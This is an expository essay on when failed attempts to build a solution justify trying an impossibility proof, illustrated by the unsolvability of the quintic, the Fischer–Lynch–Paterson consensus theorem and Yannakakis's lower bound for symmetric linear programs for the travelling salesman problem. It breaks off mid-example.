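# When repeated failures to construct a solution justify attempting an impossibility proof

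## Failed constructions, obstructions and impossibility proofs

Much of the work in mathematics and computer science consists of trying to build something that meets a stated requirement, such as a formula that solves every equation of some kind or a protocol that lets a group of computers agree even if one of them crashes. Each candidate is a construction, whether it is an algorithm, a formula, a training scheme or a proof. After several constructions fail, a researcher has to decide whether to try another or to look for an obstruction, which is a feature of the problem that makes every construction in some class fail. If she can turn an obstruction into an argument without gaps, she has an impossibility proof, which shows that no construction in a precisely defined class meets the requirement.

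One common piece of advice is to study the failures themselves. *Why Do We Fail?* (2014), a blog post by a researcher in program analysis, recommends that after repeated failures one should look for a pattern in the failed attempts instead of in the problem. In its example, a programmer tests a program but finds no input that makes it misbehave. Instead of inventing more inputs, she asks why each of the old ones did no harm. The answer may cover a whole class of inputs, which she can then skip, or even all inputs, which would prove the program correct. The attempts have to be serious, because one that fails for a trivial reason carries little information. The post doesn't specify how many failures should prompt the switch. Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, recommends going back and forth between trying to construct a solution and trying to prove that none exists.

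### One construction against all of them

A goal is possible if at least one construction in the class under consideration meets the requirement, and impossible if every one fails. One success therefore proves that the goal is possible, but a failure rules out only the construction that was tried. If the class is infinite, as it is for algorithms, a thousand failures still leave infinitely many candidates untested. Repeated failures may make impossibility more probable, but they can't prove it.

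An impossibility proof also takes more groundwork than a construction. Someone who presents a working construction only has to show that it works, without describing the alternatives. People used algorithms for centuries without a definition of "algorithm". Alan Turing needed one to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, because a claim about every program requires a definition of a program. In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, the computer scientist Lipton (2009) finds Turing's result compelling because the definition is so clearly the right one. He is much less impressed by impossibility proofs in general, since each is only as strong as its assumptions about what a builder may do, and in his experience the case for those assumptions often rests on anecdote. If the assumptions exclude a move that builders can make, the theorem may be true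 without ruling out the construction they want. When Lipton sees a proof that no method of type X works, he looks hard at methods outside X.

### Four kinds of negative result

"It can't be done" may mean any of four things, and they call for different next steps.

- The goal may be impossible outright. *No-Go Theorems* (2013), a post on Lipton's blog, describes 18 vectors in four-dimensional space that form nine bases, with every vector in exactly two of them. Nobody can label each vector 0 or 1 so that every basis contains exactly one 1: counting the 1s basis by basis counts each vector twice and gives an even total, and nine is odd.
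- The goal may be impossible within a restricted class. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that straightedge and compass cannot trisect every angle, but a ruler with marks on it can.
- A given method may be unable to reach the goal, which leaves the goal itself open. A proof of this kind is a barrier. The open question whether P equals NP asks, roughly, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Baker, Gill and Solovay described two imaginary subroutines, or oracles. With the first the answer is yes, with the second it is no, so an argument that works the same way whatever the oracle cannot settle the real question.
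- The goal may be impossible only under a stronger definition than anyone needs. Turing's theorem concerns a test that works for all programs, yet a program whose loops all have fixed bounds plainly halts, and Byron Cook's TERMINATOR project at Microsoft had good success in finding programs that could hang an operating system.

Only the first of these justifies giving up the goal as stated. After a restricted-class result, the builder should look for constructions just outside the class. After a barrier she needs a new method, and in the halting case she should aim for a weaker result.

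A result that rules out only a restricted class is easily mistaken for an outright impossibility. The puzzle about the 18 vectors, whose labelling is impossible outright, is a form of the Kochen–Specker theorem in physics. The theorem also applies to "hidden-variable" theories, which explain quantum randomness by facts that ordinary quantum mechanics leaves out. *No-Go Theorems* points out that it excludes only some of these theories, and Bohmian mechanics is not one of them. Many people nevertheless believe that it excludes them all.

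### Switching too late, and giving up too early

Researchers can keep attempting a construction long after there is good evidence of an obstruction. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had shown how to construct certain regular polygons with ruler and compass, warned readers not to waste time on others, such as those with 7, 11 or 13 sides, because they could not be constructed. He claimed to have a proof but did not print the details, as Sørensen (2010) notes in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*. Even a printed proof may not end such attempts. Amateurs kept looking for a general ruler-and-compass method of trisecting angles after it was proved impossible in 1837.

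The opposite error, premature pessimism, is to treat a goal as impossible, or stop working on it, before anyone has shown an obstruction. Lipton recalls a paper from the early 1900s that carefully argued that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was sound, except that the argument tacitly assumed the rocket's mass was constant, when a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. Lipton says he has lost the reference, so the story rests on his memory. A better-documented case is the *New York Times*, which attacked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard in 1920 and printed its correction three days before the first moon landing. Lipton still sees value in the rocket argument's emphasis on mass, which helps explain why rockets drop stages on the way up.

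### The quintic equation

The quadratic formula uses only ordinary arithmetic and a square root. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians found similar formulas for cubic and quartic equations (degrees three and four). Their successors wanted a general solution in radicals for the quintic, the equation of degree five. Such a solution would give the roots of any quintic from its coefficients by finitely many additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and root extractions.

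The known methods all reduced the equation to an auxiliary equation of lower degree, solved that, and worked back. A cubic reduces to a quadratic in this way, and a quartic to a cubic. So people looked for a way to reduce the quintic to an equation of degree four or less. E. W. Tschirnhaus published a reduction in 1683, but Leibniz showed that it required solving an equation of degree 24. James Gregory's attempt led to an auxiliary equation of degree six. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1732 that an auxiliary equation of degree four exists, but he never found it. In Sørensen's account, these attempts were largely trial and error, and there was little dispute that a solution existed.

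Mathematicians made fewer serious attempts to solve the quintic between the solution of the quartic and 1770 than the gap of more than two centuries suggests. Derbyshire (2006), in *Unknown Quantity*, writes that they neglected the problem for much of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, when newer subjects offered easier rewards. The period is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that repeated failures didn't change anyone's estimate of whether a solution existed.

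Joseph-Louis Lagrange changed the question in 1770–71 by asking why the old methods had worked. He went through all the known methods for cubics and quartics and found, as Hollings puts it in Oxford lecture slides, that the solutions of the auxiliary equation are in every case functions of the roots of the original one. The degree of the auxiliary equation is then the number of different values that such a function takes when the roots are rearranged. The equation with exactly those values as its solutions has coefficients that stay the same however the roots are rearranged, so by a known theorem they can be computed from the coefficients of the original equation. A function that takes few values therefore gives an auxiliary equation of low degree.

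For a cubic with roots $x_1, x_2, x_3$ the useful expression is

$$t = x_1 + \omega x_2 + \omega^2 x_3,$$

where $\omega$ is a cube root of 1 other than 1 itself. Three roots have six orderings, and $t$ takes six values. But shifting every root one place along only multiplies $t$ by a power of $\omega$, and cubing removes that factor, so $t^3$ takes just two values and satisfies a quadratic. For a quartic, the square of $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ takes three values under the 24 orderings, which gives a cubic.

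Five roots have 120 orderings. The matching expression, which uses a fifth root of 1, takes 120 values, and its fifth power takes 24. In Derbyshire's account, Lagrange gets stuck there, but one more step is possible. *On Equations of the Fifth Degree*, written by Hamilton in 1842, explains how the fifth power splits into five terms, one of which takes only six values. Once that term is known, an equation of degree four yields the rest. The auxiliary equation had degree two for the cubic and three for the quartic, but it has degree six for the quintic, so this route requires first solving an equation of higher degree than the original.

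Lagrange did not conclude that the quintic was unsolvable, but wrote that any solution must depend on functions of the roots other than these. He had good reason for caution, since the quartic had also looked unpromising. Derbyshire describes how its auxiliary equation starts at degree 24, falls to degree six, and only then turns out to be effectively a cubic. Lagrange had not ruled out some other expression in five roots that takes only three or four values. He judged that the search would need too many calculations and that its success was seriously in doubt, so he put it off and never came back to it. Hamilton later put the strength of the evidence about right when he said that Lagrange's principles explain why the known methods succeed and "tend to discourage the hope" of a similar one above degree four.

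Gauss wrote in 1801 that there was little doubt the problem was impossible, but he published no argument. By the definition above this was premature pessimism, though he was right. Paolo Ruffini had already published a proof in 1799. He showed that no expression in five quantities takes exactly three or four values, which ruled out a possibility Lagrange had left open. But his proof had a gap, because he assumed without proof that every radical inside a supposed formula is a rational function of the equation's roots. He published five versions, the last in 1813, and few people read them.

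In 1821, as an eighteen-year-old schoolboy in Christiania (now Oslo), Niels Henrik Abel believed that he had found a formula for solving the quintic. Hardly anyone in Norway could judge it, so a professor sent the manuscript to the mathematician Ferdinand Degen in Copenhagen. Degen asked for a fuller derivation and a worked example, and suggested $x^5 - 2x^4 + 3x^2 - 4x + 5 = 0$. According to MacTutor's *Niels Henrik Abel*, Abel found his mistake while trying to produce the example. Sørensen thinks so too, but is a little more cautious because the manuscript has not survived. According to another biographical account from MacTutor, Degen could find no fault in the reasoning. If so, a single example revealed a mistake that an expert had missed.

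Rice (2025) writes in *Abel Answers* that Abel then turned to proving that no solution exists. The switch may have been less abrupt than this suggests, since three years passed before the proof and Abel published on functional equations and integrals in the meantime.

The proof appeared in 1824 as a six-page pamphlet, printed at Abel's own expense, and in a fuller version in 1826 in August Leopold Crelle's new journal. The fuller version begins by defining the class of expressions that can be built from the coefficients by arithmetic and root extraction. Abel described their general form and sorted them by how deeply the roots nest. He then proved what Ruffini had assumed, which let him relate the degree of each root extraction to the number of values an expression takes when the equation's five roots are permuted. A theorem of Augustin-Louis Cauchy excludes three and four values. Abel derived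 a contradiction from each of the remaining cases, two and five, and so proved that no general formula in radicals exists for the quintic.

This impossibility covers only a restricted class of solutions. Some quintics, such as $x^5 = 2$, have solutions in radicals, and one can compute numerical solutions to any given quintic as accurately as needed. The title of Abel's 1824 paper states the impossibility of solving the general equation of the fifth degree but, as Sørensen remarks, omits the essential words "by algebraic means".

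Some mathematicians also kept trying to construct a solution. In 1840 Gerolamo Badano, a professor in Genoa, published a new system of radical expressions for the 24 values in Lagrange's analysis. Hamilton accepted that a general solution in radicals was impossible, but he still wrote a 48-page paper to find out whether Badano's expressions could help with the quintic or, if not, why they failed.

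## Distributed consensus, where failed algorithms led to an impossibility proof

More than two and a half centuries passed between the solution of the quartic and Abel's proof, but in the summer of 1982 the computer scientists Nancy Lynch, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson took only a few weeks to go from hoping for an algorithm to proving that none exists. Their problem was consensus, in which several computers connected by a network have to agree on a value even if one of them crashes. Databases face this problem whenever a transaction involves several machines. The machines must all install the results or all discard them, because otherwise their records no longer match.

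### Consensus with one crash

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), consider two or more processes, each of which starts with an input of 0 or 1. The processes exchange messages, and a process decides by recording a 0 or a 1 that it can't change afterwards. A protocol has to meet three conditions:

- No two processes ever decide differently.
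- Both 0 and 1 are possible decisions, perhaps from different inputs. This excludes a protocol that always picks 0.
- Some process eventually decides, even if one process has stopped.

The system is asynchronous, which means that there is no limit on how slowly a process runs or how long a message takes. Without synchronised clocks or a way to detect crashes, the processes can't distinguish a crashed process from a slow one. The other assumptions make consensus easier. Every message arrives exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order. At most one process fails, and it fails by stopping, never by sending false messages. Only one process has to decide, although a useful protocol would need every working process to do so. These easier conditions make the theorem stronger, because the impossibility also holds under harsher ones.

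### From a hoped-for algorithm to a proof

There were good reasons to expect an algorithm. Researchers already had consensus algorithms for synchronous systems, where all processes work in lock-step rounds and a missing message therefore reveals a failure. Lynch had also worked on approximate agreement, in which processes start with real numbers and only have to end up close together, and those algorithms carried over to asynchronous systems fairly easily. In a *Communications of the ACM* Q&A, she says that she first thought the group might find an algorithm for exact agreement as well. When their attempts failed, they began alternating between looking for an impossibility result and looking for an algorithm until they had the proof, which they formulated neatly only later.

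Lynch's other accounts differ slightly. Lynch (1989), in the survey *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, writes that the group first guessed that a solution existed if there were enough processes for the number of faults. Lynch (2024), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls that she didn't know how the problem would turn out and worked in both directions. The 1989 account is the closest to the events and agrees with the interview, so the group probably started out expecting an algorithm. Lynch doesn't say in any of the three accounts how many algorithms failed before the group changed direction.

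### How the proof works

A configuration consists of the internal state of every process and all messages still in transit. In one step, one process receives a message (or finds that none has arrived), updates its state and perhaps sends messages. Fischer and colleagues call a configuration bivalent if the system can still reach either decision from it, and univalent if only one decision remains possible. They assume that a protocol meets all three conditions, then show that some order of events keeps the system in bivalent configurations for ever.

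They begin by showing that at least one starting configuration is bivalent. Suppose that the inputs alone always fixed the outcome. Take three processes and a protocol that decides 0 from the inputs 000 and 1 from the inputs 111, and change one input at a time, from 000 to 001, 011 and then 111. Somewhere in this chain, changing the input of a single process, $p$, switches the outcome from 0 to 1. If $p$ crashes before it does anything, the others must still decide. They have heard nothing from $p$, so they can take the same steps with the inputs just before the switch as with those just after it, and reach the same decision. So for at least one of these two sets of inputs, the inputs did not fix the outcome. The same argument works for any number of processes.

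The next step is central to the proof. Fischer and colleagues show that, from any bivalent configuration, any message $e$ waiting for some process $p$ can be delivered, possibly after other events, so that the resulting configuration is still bivalent.

Suppose this were false. Then delivering $e$ would settle the outcome whenever it happened. Since both decisions are still reachable, delivering $e$ would settle it as 0 at some points and as 1 at others. There must then be two configurations, one step apart, where delivering $e$ leads to different outcomes. Say the outcome is 0 in the earlier configuration and 1 in the later one, which is reached by a single event $e'$. (The argument is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged.) There are two cases.

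1. If $e'$ happens at a different process from $e$, the order of the two events makes no difference to the resulting configuration. Delivering $e$ first settles the outcome as 0, yet delivering $e'$ after it leads to a configuration with outcome 1. This is a contradiction.
2. If both events happen at $p$, let $p$ fall silent just before either of them. The other processes can't tell whether $p$ has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. But $p$ may only be slow. If it now wakes up and receives $e$, the system is in a configuration with outcome 0. If it goes through $e'$ and then $e$, the outcome is 1. The others have already decided, so one of these outcomes contradicts their decision.

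Repeating the previous step of the proof produces an endless run. The run starts from a bivalent configuration, with the processes in a queue. Each time, the process at the front receives its oldest waiting message in a way that keeps the system bivalent, then moves to the back. Every process keeps taking steps and every message eventually arrives, but no process ever decides, which violates the third condition.

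No process crashes in this run. The possibility of a crash is enough for the proof, because it means the other processes must be able to decide without $p$, and the contradiction in case 2 depends on that ability.

### What the failing protocols had in common

A proof by contradiction can show that no protocol works but give little idea of where a particular one goes wrong. Lynch therefore prefers the argument as Michael Bridgeland and Ronald Watro later reorganised it. They showed that any asynchronous consensus protocol that works when nothing fails, and that starts from a bivalent configuration, can reach a point where one process, which they call a decider, can settle the outcome either way by itself. If the decider stops at that point, the other processes can't tell whether it has already decided, or which value it chose. They may wait for ever, or they may choose a value that contradicts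 the decider's.

Engineers had already noticed something like this. The protocols then in use for committing database transactions all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when a delay in one process could leave every other process waiting. According to Lynch, one system designer reacted to the theorem with "of course", because her experience with such protocols had led her to believe that something of the kind was impossible. But Lynch doubts that the designer would have known exactly what was impossible. The repeated failures were evidence of a real obstruction, but didn't show how far it extended.

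### Working on both directions

Lynch's survey draws on more than 100 impossibility results and includes advice on how to find one. She recommends first trying a reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve a problem already known to be impossible. This avoids having to build a proof from scratch. Jennifer Welch used a reduction to derive another group's impossibility result about partly asynchronous systems directly from the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem.

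If no reduction turns up, a researcher can turn to intuition, but Lynch has limited trust in it. She recalls that her own intuitions about which way a result would go were wrong about 50 per cent of the time, though this estimate isn't based on a tally. If it is even roughly right, a specialist who picks a direction by intuition and stays with it will often spend her time trying to prove something false. Lynch therefore works on one direction until she gets stuck and then turns to the other. Alternating takes extra effort, which one can analyze as a formal search problem, but it also lets a failure in one direction help with the other.

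Her clearest example of a failed algorithm leading to an impossibility proof comes from before the 1982 theorem. It concerned synchronous systems with Byzantine failures, in which faulty processes can send arbitrary and conflicting messages. Around 1980 Leslie Lamport, another founder of the field, brought her a manuscript with algorithms that took $t+1$ rounds to reach agreement despite $t$ faulty processes. She thought a faster algorithm must exist. She and Fischer spent several days alternating between devising algorithms and attempting impossibility proofs. They found a counterexample to each algorithm, and eventually one counterexample extended to all algorithms. This gave them a lower bound, a proof that agreement requires at least a certain number of rounds of communication.

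The case of two faults shows how the proof works. We can assume that each process broadcasts its input in the first round and passes on everything it has heard in the second, since any other two-round algorithm uses at most this information. Each process then has a table of 0s and 1s. It must decide 0 if the table is all 0s and 1 if the table is all 1s. Changing the entries from 0 to 1 one at a time gives a chain of tables between these two. For each pair of neighbouring tables, there is a run with at most two faulty processes in which one working process has the first table and another has the second. These two processes have to agree, so both tables must lead to the same decision. Every table in the chain must therefore lead to the same decision, which contradicts the different decisions required for all 0s and all 1s.

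The speed of these successes is a poor guide to other fields. Lynch writes that impossibility proofs are much easier in distributed computing than in most areas, because each process sees only its own state and whatever reaches it. If a process sees the same thing in two runs, it must behave the same way in both. All the proofs in her survey rest on this fact. Lynch noted in 2024 that lower bounds are still very hard to find for ordinary algorithms running on a single computer. Attempting an impossibility proof after a few days makes more sense in a field where the proof may take only a few weeks.

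### When the impossibility proof fails instead

The same method has also led to algorithms. In the late 1970s Lynch, Fischer, James Burns and others studied mutual exclusion, the problem of ensuring that only one process at a time uses a resource. In their model, $n$ processes communicated through a single shared variable. A process could read the variable, compute a new value and write it back in one uninterruptible step. The researchers wanted to know how many different values the variable needed.

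The number of values the variable needs depends on the definition of fairness. Bounded waiting limits how often other processes may overtake one that is waiting, and the group proved that it requires at least $n+1$ values. In the proof, one process takes the resource while the others arrive in turn, each stopping while it waits. If two of them leave the variable with the same value, the processes that came before cannot tell whether the later one has arrived. They can keep taking turns among themselves and overtake it more often than the limit allows.

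A weaker requirement, called no lockout, is that every process that wants the resource eventually gets it, with no limit on overtaking. For this the group had a lower bound of $n/2$ values, under the technical assumption that processes don't remember their earlier turns. They tried to raise the bound to $n$, because it seemed very unlikely that $n$ processes could share fairly if the variable didn't have enough values for each of them to register its presence.

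The previous argument doesn't carry over, because showing lockout requires an infinite run in which a process keeps taking steps but never gets the resource. As soon as the overlooked process takes its next step, it may change the variable and reveal that it is there. The group examined why each plausible impossibility proof failed, and the reasons suggested what features a working algorithm would need. An algorithm with those features worked, using only about $n/2$ values. For 100 processes that is around 50, whereas bounded waiting needs at least 101. Lynch's later account describes the main idea of the group's algorithms as a "Virtual Supervisor", an imaginary coordinating process that the real ones take turns simulating. The supervisor's state holds most of the information needed for coordination, so the shared variable doesn't have to.

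The algorithm was complicated and impractical. Lynch calls it a counterexample algorithm, one meant to refute a conjectured impossibility. It showed that the existing lower bound of $n/2$ could barely be raised.

In another case, Lynch's group was still trying to prove that no algorithm existed when other researchers found one. Lynch, Mansour and Fekete (1988), in *The Data Link Layer*, studied how to deliver messages reliably over a channel that can lose or reorder packets. Each packet carries a header, a label that helps the receiver work out which message it belongs to. The theorem concerns protocols with a fixed, finite set of headers. Since the protocol has to tolerate lost packets, the channel can hold some back while the messages get through. It can release the old packets later, and the receiver mistakes them for a new message.

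Their proof also assumed that, in the best case, the protocol needs no more than some fixed number of packets per message. This assumption was essential, though it looked like a technicality. Hagit Attiya, Fischer, Da-Wei Wang and Lenore Zuck later found an algorithm that uses finitely many headers and has no such limit. Lynch judged it impractical because it sends more and more packets for each successive message, which makes the network slower and slower. *The Intractability of Bounded Protocols for On-Line Sequence Transmission over Non-FIFO Channels* supports that judgement by proving that, with a fixed number of headers, the number of packets needed to deliver a message grows at least in proportion to the number already delayed on the channel. The unqualified impossibility conjecture was therefore false, but the engineers' belief that such protocols are impractical was largely right.

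Alan Fekete found another counterexample algorithm, for approximate agreement. Simple algorithms for this problem take an average in each round and ignore earlier rounds. Lynch and others had proved a limit on how quickly such algorithms can bring the processes' values together, and a weaker limit for algorithms in general. Fekete's algorithm uses the earlier rounds to detect some of the faulty processes and then ignores their values, so it can converge faster than the limit for simple algorithms allows. Like trisecting an angle with a marked ruler, his construction was just outside the class that the negative result covered.

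### Why impossibility proofs need precise problems

Before this work, papers on mutual exclusion had presented one algorithm after another without a formal model, and each seemed to solve a slightly different problem. Armin Cremers and Thomas Hibbard obtained results on two processes before Lynch's group did. They wanted to prove only that two values of the shared variable are too few for fair mutual exclusion, but most of the effort went into defining the problem.

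For instance, if the definition allows a process to take the resource and then stop for good, no algorithm can guarantee progress, and the problem is impossible for a trivial reason. The definition must also say that processes can request the resource at any time. Otherwise an algorithm could satisfy it by preventing all requests. Someone who only wants an algorithm may never notice such loopholes, because nobody would build the absurd protocols that exploit them, but an impossibility proof has to rule out those protocols too.

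Lynch found that it usually takes several attempts to get such a definition right. Once there is a proof, one can remove the assumptions it didn't use. Her group did this with consensus. They first had a stricter condition on how the decision must relate to the inputs, then weakened it to require only that both values be possible, which made the theorem broad enough to cover database commits. They also noticed that the proof still works if a process can send a message to all the others in a single step. The packet-header case shows why this care is worthwhile, because the claimed theorem would have been false if the group had left out its technical-looking assumption.

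### Ways around the theorem

A precise theorem also shows system designers which assumptions to change. In *Distributed Consensus*, the engineer Brooker complains that people commonly take the theorem to mean distributed consensus is impossible. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results do not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice, and called for more realistic timing assumptions and less stringent requirements.

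One assumption is that processes are deterministic, so that a process's state and the message it receives fix what it does next. Michael Ben-Or published an algorithm in 1983 that lets them toss coins as well. In Brooker's description, with $N$ processes of which up to $t$ may fail, each round goes as follows:

1. Each process broadcasts its current value and waits for $N-t$ values. It can't wait for more, since $t$ processes may have crashed.
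2. If more than $N/2$ of the processes sent the same value, it broadcasts that value as a candidate. Otherwise it broadcasts that it is unsure. Two different values can't both have a majority, so there is never more than one candidate value in a round.
3. It waits for $N-t$ of these second messages. If more than $t$ of them name a candidate, it decides on that value. If at least one does, it adopts the value for the next round. If none does, it picks 0 or 1 at random.

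If all processes start with the same value, they decide in the first round. Otherwise, the coin tosses eventually produce enough agreement for a decision. An endless run is conceivable but has probability zero. Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five processes and one fault, and the algorithm needed surprisingly few rounds. The theorem still holds for deterministic protocols, but a builder who can accept termination with probability one can still achieve consensus.

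Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer changed the assumption about timing instead. In the simplest version of their model, sometimes called partial synchrony, messages may take arbitrarily long at first, but after some point there is a limit on the delay. Lynch explains that they gave the requirements different priorities. Processes must never disagree, whatever the network does, but they only have to reach a decision once the limit takes effect. If processes fail only by crashing, the algorithm works as long as a majority keep running. These priorities suit databases well, because a delayed transaction usually does less damage than two machines with contradictory records.

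A failure detector gives each process a list of the others suspected of having crashed, which removes the assumption that a crashed process looks exactly like a slow one. The detector can make mistakes, as long as they eventually become limited enough for the processes to stop waiting for a crashed one and to let a working one finish its work. In practice, a detector may rely on time-outs, which the original theorem excludes because it allows no assumptions about delays.

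The timing of the crash also matters. Fischer and colleagues included a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later. Each process waits until it has heard from enough others to form a majority with them, which means two others if there are five processes. The processes then exchange lists of whom they heard from and trace the links back. Exactly one group has links among all its members and none leading in from outside. Every live process can identify this group and apply the same fixed rule to its members' inputs, so they all reach the same decision. Up to two of the five can be dead at the start, whereas a single later death at the wrong moment is enough to defeat any deterministic protocol in the original model.

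Lynch describes a team of system designers who learned from the theorem that the guarantee they believed their system provided was impossible. They kept the project and revised their claims about what the system did.

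## Linear programs for the travelling salesman problem

Ted Swart, a mathematician at the University of Guelph in Canada, claimed to have a fast method for the travelling salesman problem, which would prove that P equals NP. His construction was too complicated to check, so in 1987 Mihalis Yannakakis, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, turned to an impossibility proof, as Lynch and her colleagues had when their own algorithms failed.

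### Writing the problem as a linear program

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits each of $n$ cities once and returns to its start. Twenty cities allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ tours, too many to try one by one. No known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$.

If roads connect only some pairs of cities, even finding out whether a tour exists is hard. This is the Hamiltonian circuit problem. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, recounts how Richard Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions computers can quickly check. A fast method for the travelling salesman problem would also solve the Hamiltonian circuit problem, since one can give existing roads length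 1 and missing ones length 2, then see whether the shortest tour has length $n$, the number of cities.

A linear program is the problem of finding the lowest value of a linear expression, such as $3x + 2y$, when the variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities, such as $x + y \ge 4$. Computers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size. Swart therefore needed only a polynomial-size program whose solution is always the shortest tour.

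A linear program for the travelling salesman problem has a variable $x_{ij}$ for each pair of cities $i$ and $j$, equal to 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if not. Each tour is a point, and its length is a linear expression in the variables. All weighted averages of tours together form a shape with flat sides, called the TSP polytope, whose corners are the tours. A linear expression always takes its lowest value over such a shape at some corner, so minimising the length over the polytope gives the shortest tour.

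The polytope is difficult to describe by inequalities. The obvious ones require every variable to lie between 0 and 1 and the variables at each city to add up to 2. These still allow several separate loops, which further inequalities can exclude, but fractional solutions remain. For example, six cities can form two triangles, with a road from each corner of one triangle to the matching corner of the other. If the three connecting roads have the value 1 and the sides of the triangles have the value ½, the values at every city add up to 2, and there are no separate loops. But this solution cannot be an average of tours, because each of those tours would have to use all three connecting roads and no others between the triangles, and a tour crosses between the triangles an even number of times.

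Another inequality can exclude this solution too, but the polytope has exponentially many sides, and a program that uses only the variables $x_{ij}$ needs an inequality for each side. Swart added new variables. An extended formulation of a polytope is a system of linear equations and inequalities in the original variables and some new ones, such that a point belongs to the polytope exactly when some choice of the new variables satisfies the system. The size of the formulation is its number of inequalities.

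New variables can shorten the description of a polytope. An octahedron has eight faces and so needs eight inequalities in $x$, $y$ and $z$. But its points are the weighted averages of its six corners, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. With the weights as new variables, six inequalities are enough. The reduction can be much larger. For spanning trees, the networks that connect $n$ nodes without forming a loop, new variables let about $n^3$ inequalities replace an exponential number.

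### Swart's claim

Swart's report of February 1986 was titled "P = NP". A few days before April Fools' Day, the computer scientist Jon Turner posted its abstract online and asked whether it was for real. According to the abstract, the linear program had variables with up to eight subscripts. If each subscript can take $n$ values, that makes about $n^8$ variables, or 100 million for ten cities. A revised version had about $n^{10}$ variables.

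*Barriers to P=NP Proofs* (2012), a post on Lipton's blog, describes what followed as a game between "makers" and "breakers". The breakers found errors in Swart's first method, he repaired it, and they found more. In a comment on the post, Stephen Gismondi, Swart's student and later colleague, recalls that the original work failed because of fractional solutions. Yet when he and Swart ran similar programs, up to a reasonable size, they never found one. They needed a graph with no tour for which the program still had a solution, and their best candidate was too large for them to test. Michael Robson had presented theoretical counterexamples before Yannakakis's proof.

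Each error refuted only the version that contained it. In *On Extended LP Formulations*, a column for the newsletter *Optima*, Yannakakis (2011) recalls that the program's size and complexity made it hard to tell what its variables and constraints did. He concluded that "some methodology was needed" to find out whether extra variables could work even in principle. He thought the approach was reasonable for anyone who believed that P equals NP. He also had a more practical motive. For some problems, the only known polynomial-time method was the ellipsoid algorithm, which is slow in practice, and a small linear program would have allowed faster methods.

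### Why no small symmetric program works

Yannakakis presented his theorem in 1988. The journal version, *Expressing Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Linear Programs* (1991), calls a linear program symmetric if, for every renumbering of the cities, the new variables can be rearranged so that the set of solutions stays the same. Swart's program had this property. One of its variables, for example, was 1 if the tour went from city $i$ to city $j$ on its $k$th step after leaving city $r$. The constraints on these variables had the same form for all cities, so renumbering the cities only reordered the constraints.

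The theorem is that every symmetric linear program for the TSP polytope has exponential size, at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$ once $n$ is large. Yannakakis found it easier to prove this first for perfect matchings, which divide an even number of nodes into pairs. If a group contains an odd number of nodes, they can't all pair off with one another, so at least one edge of the matching must leave the group. The matching polytope has an inequality for every such group, and there are exponentially many groups. The proof supposes that a symmetric program has too few variables and then constructs a false solution:

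1. If the program has fewer than $\binom{n}{k}$ variables, for some $k$ below $n/4$, then renumbering the nodes can turn a variable into only a limited number of others. A theorem about groups of permutations then implies that each variable depends on at most $k$ nodes.
2. One can therefore replace the variables with standard ones. There is one for each set of at most $k$ pairs, and it equals 1 if the matching contains all those pairs. The new program is at least as powerful as the old one.
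3. Now split the nodes into two odd groups of more than $2k$ nodes each. Yannakakis constructs values that satisfy every constraint of the new program but put 0 on every edge between the groups. No average of perfect matchings does this.

He then extended the result to tours by a reduction, the method Lynch recommends trying first. He took two copies of the set of nodes and joined each node to its twin through an extra node with no other edges. A tour must pass through every extra node, so each node in the first copy has exactly one other edge in the tour, and these edges form a perfect matching. Every perfect matching of the first copy can arise this way, so a small symmetric program for tours would give one for matchings.

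Swart's program was symmetric and had polynomial size, so it had to be wrong, as did any repair that kept both properties. According to *Barriers to P=NP Proofs*, the breakers no longer had to examine each program's details. A referee only had to check its size and symmetry. Yannakakis also proved that if a symmetric program of less than exponential size allows every tour, it must allow a solution whose non-zero variables form a graph with no tour. So the kind of counterexample Gismondi remembers looking for had to exist for programs like Swart's.

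Several similar attempts followed. Yannakakis writes that they were generally symmetric or nearly so. Some singled out one city as the start of the tour, but the bound holds even for programs that single out a constant fraction of the cities. Instead of relying on the theorem, *Report on article* (2006) gave counterexamples to particular claims of this kind.

### Asymmetric programs can be smaller

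The theorem didn't cover asymmetric programs. Yannakakis wrote, "We do not think that asymmetry helps much", and left the proof as an open problem. Kaibel, Pashkovich and Theis (2009) showed in *Symmetry Matters for Sizes of Extended Formulations* that asymmetry can help a great deal for matchings with about $\log n$ edges. Every symmetric program for these matchings has size at least $n^{c \log n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, but some asymmetric program has polynomial size.

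Kaibel (2011) explains the construction in *Extended Formulations in Combinatorial Optimization*. For matchings with $k$ edges, it colours the nodes with $2k$ colours and considers only the matchings whose $2k$ endpoints all have different colours. For a single colouring, a polynomial-size program describes these matchings. With a polynomial number of well-chosen colourings, every matching of $k$ edges has endpoints of different colours in at least one of them. A standard technique then combines the programs into one whose size is roughly the sum of their sizes. Since the colourings treat nodes differently, renumbering the nodes can change the program.

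This made the restriction to symmetric programs look more important than Yannakakis had expected, although it didn't provide a small program for the travelling salesman problem. Someone trying to construct one could now point to a case where a construction that was impossible with symmetry became possible without it.

### Removing the symmetry condition

Yannakakis had already found a way to study all extended formulations at once. For each inequality that describes a polytope and each of its corners, the slack is the amount by which the corner satisfies the inequality with room to spare. Take the square with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. With a row for each of the inequalities $x \ge 0$, $y \ge 0$, $x \le 1$ and $y \le 1$, and a column for each corner in that order, its slack matrix is

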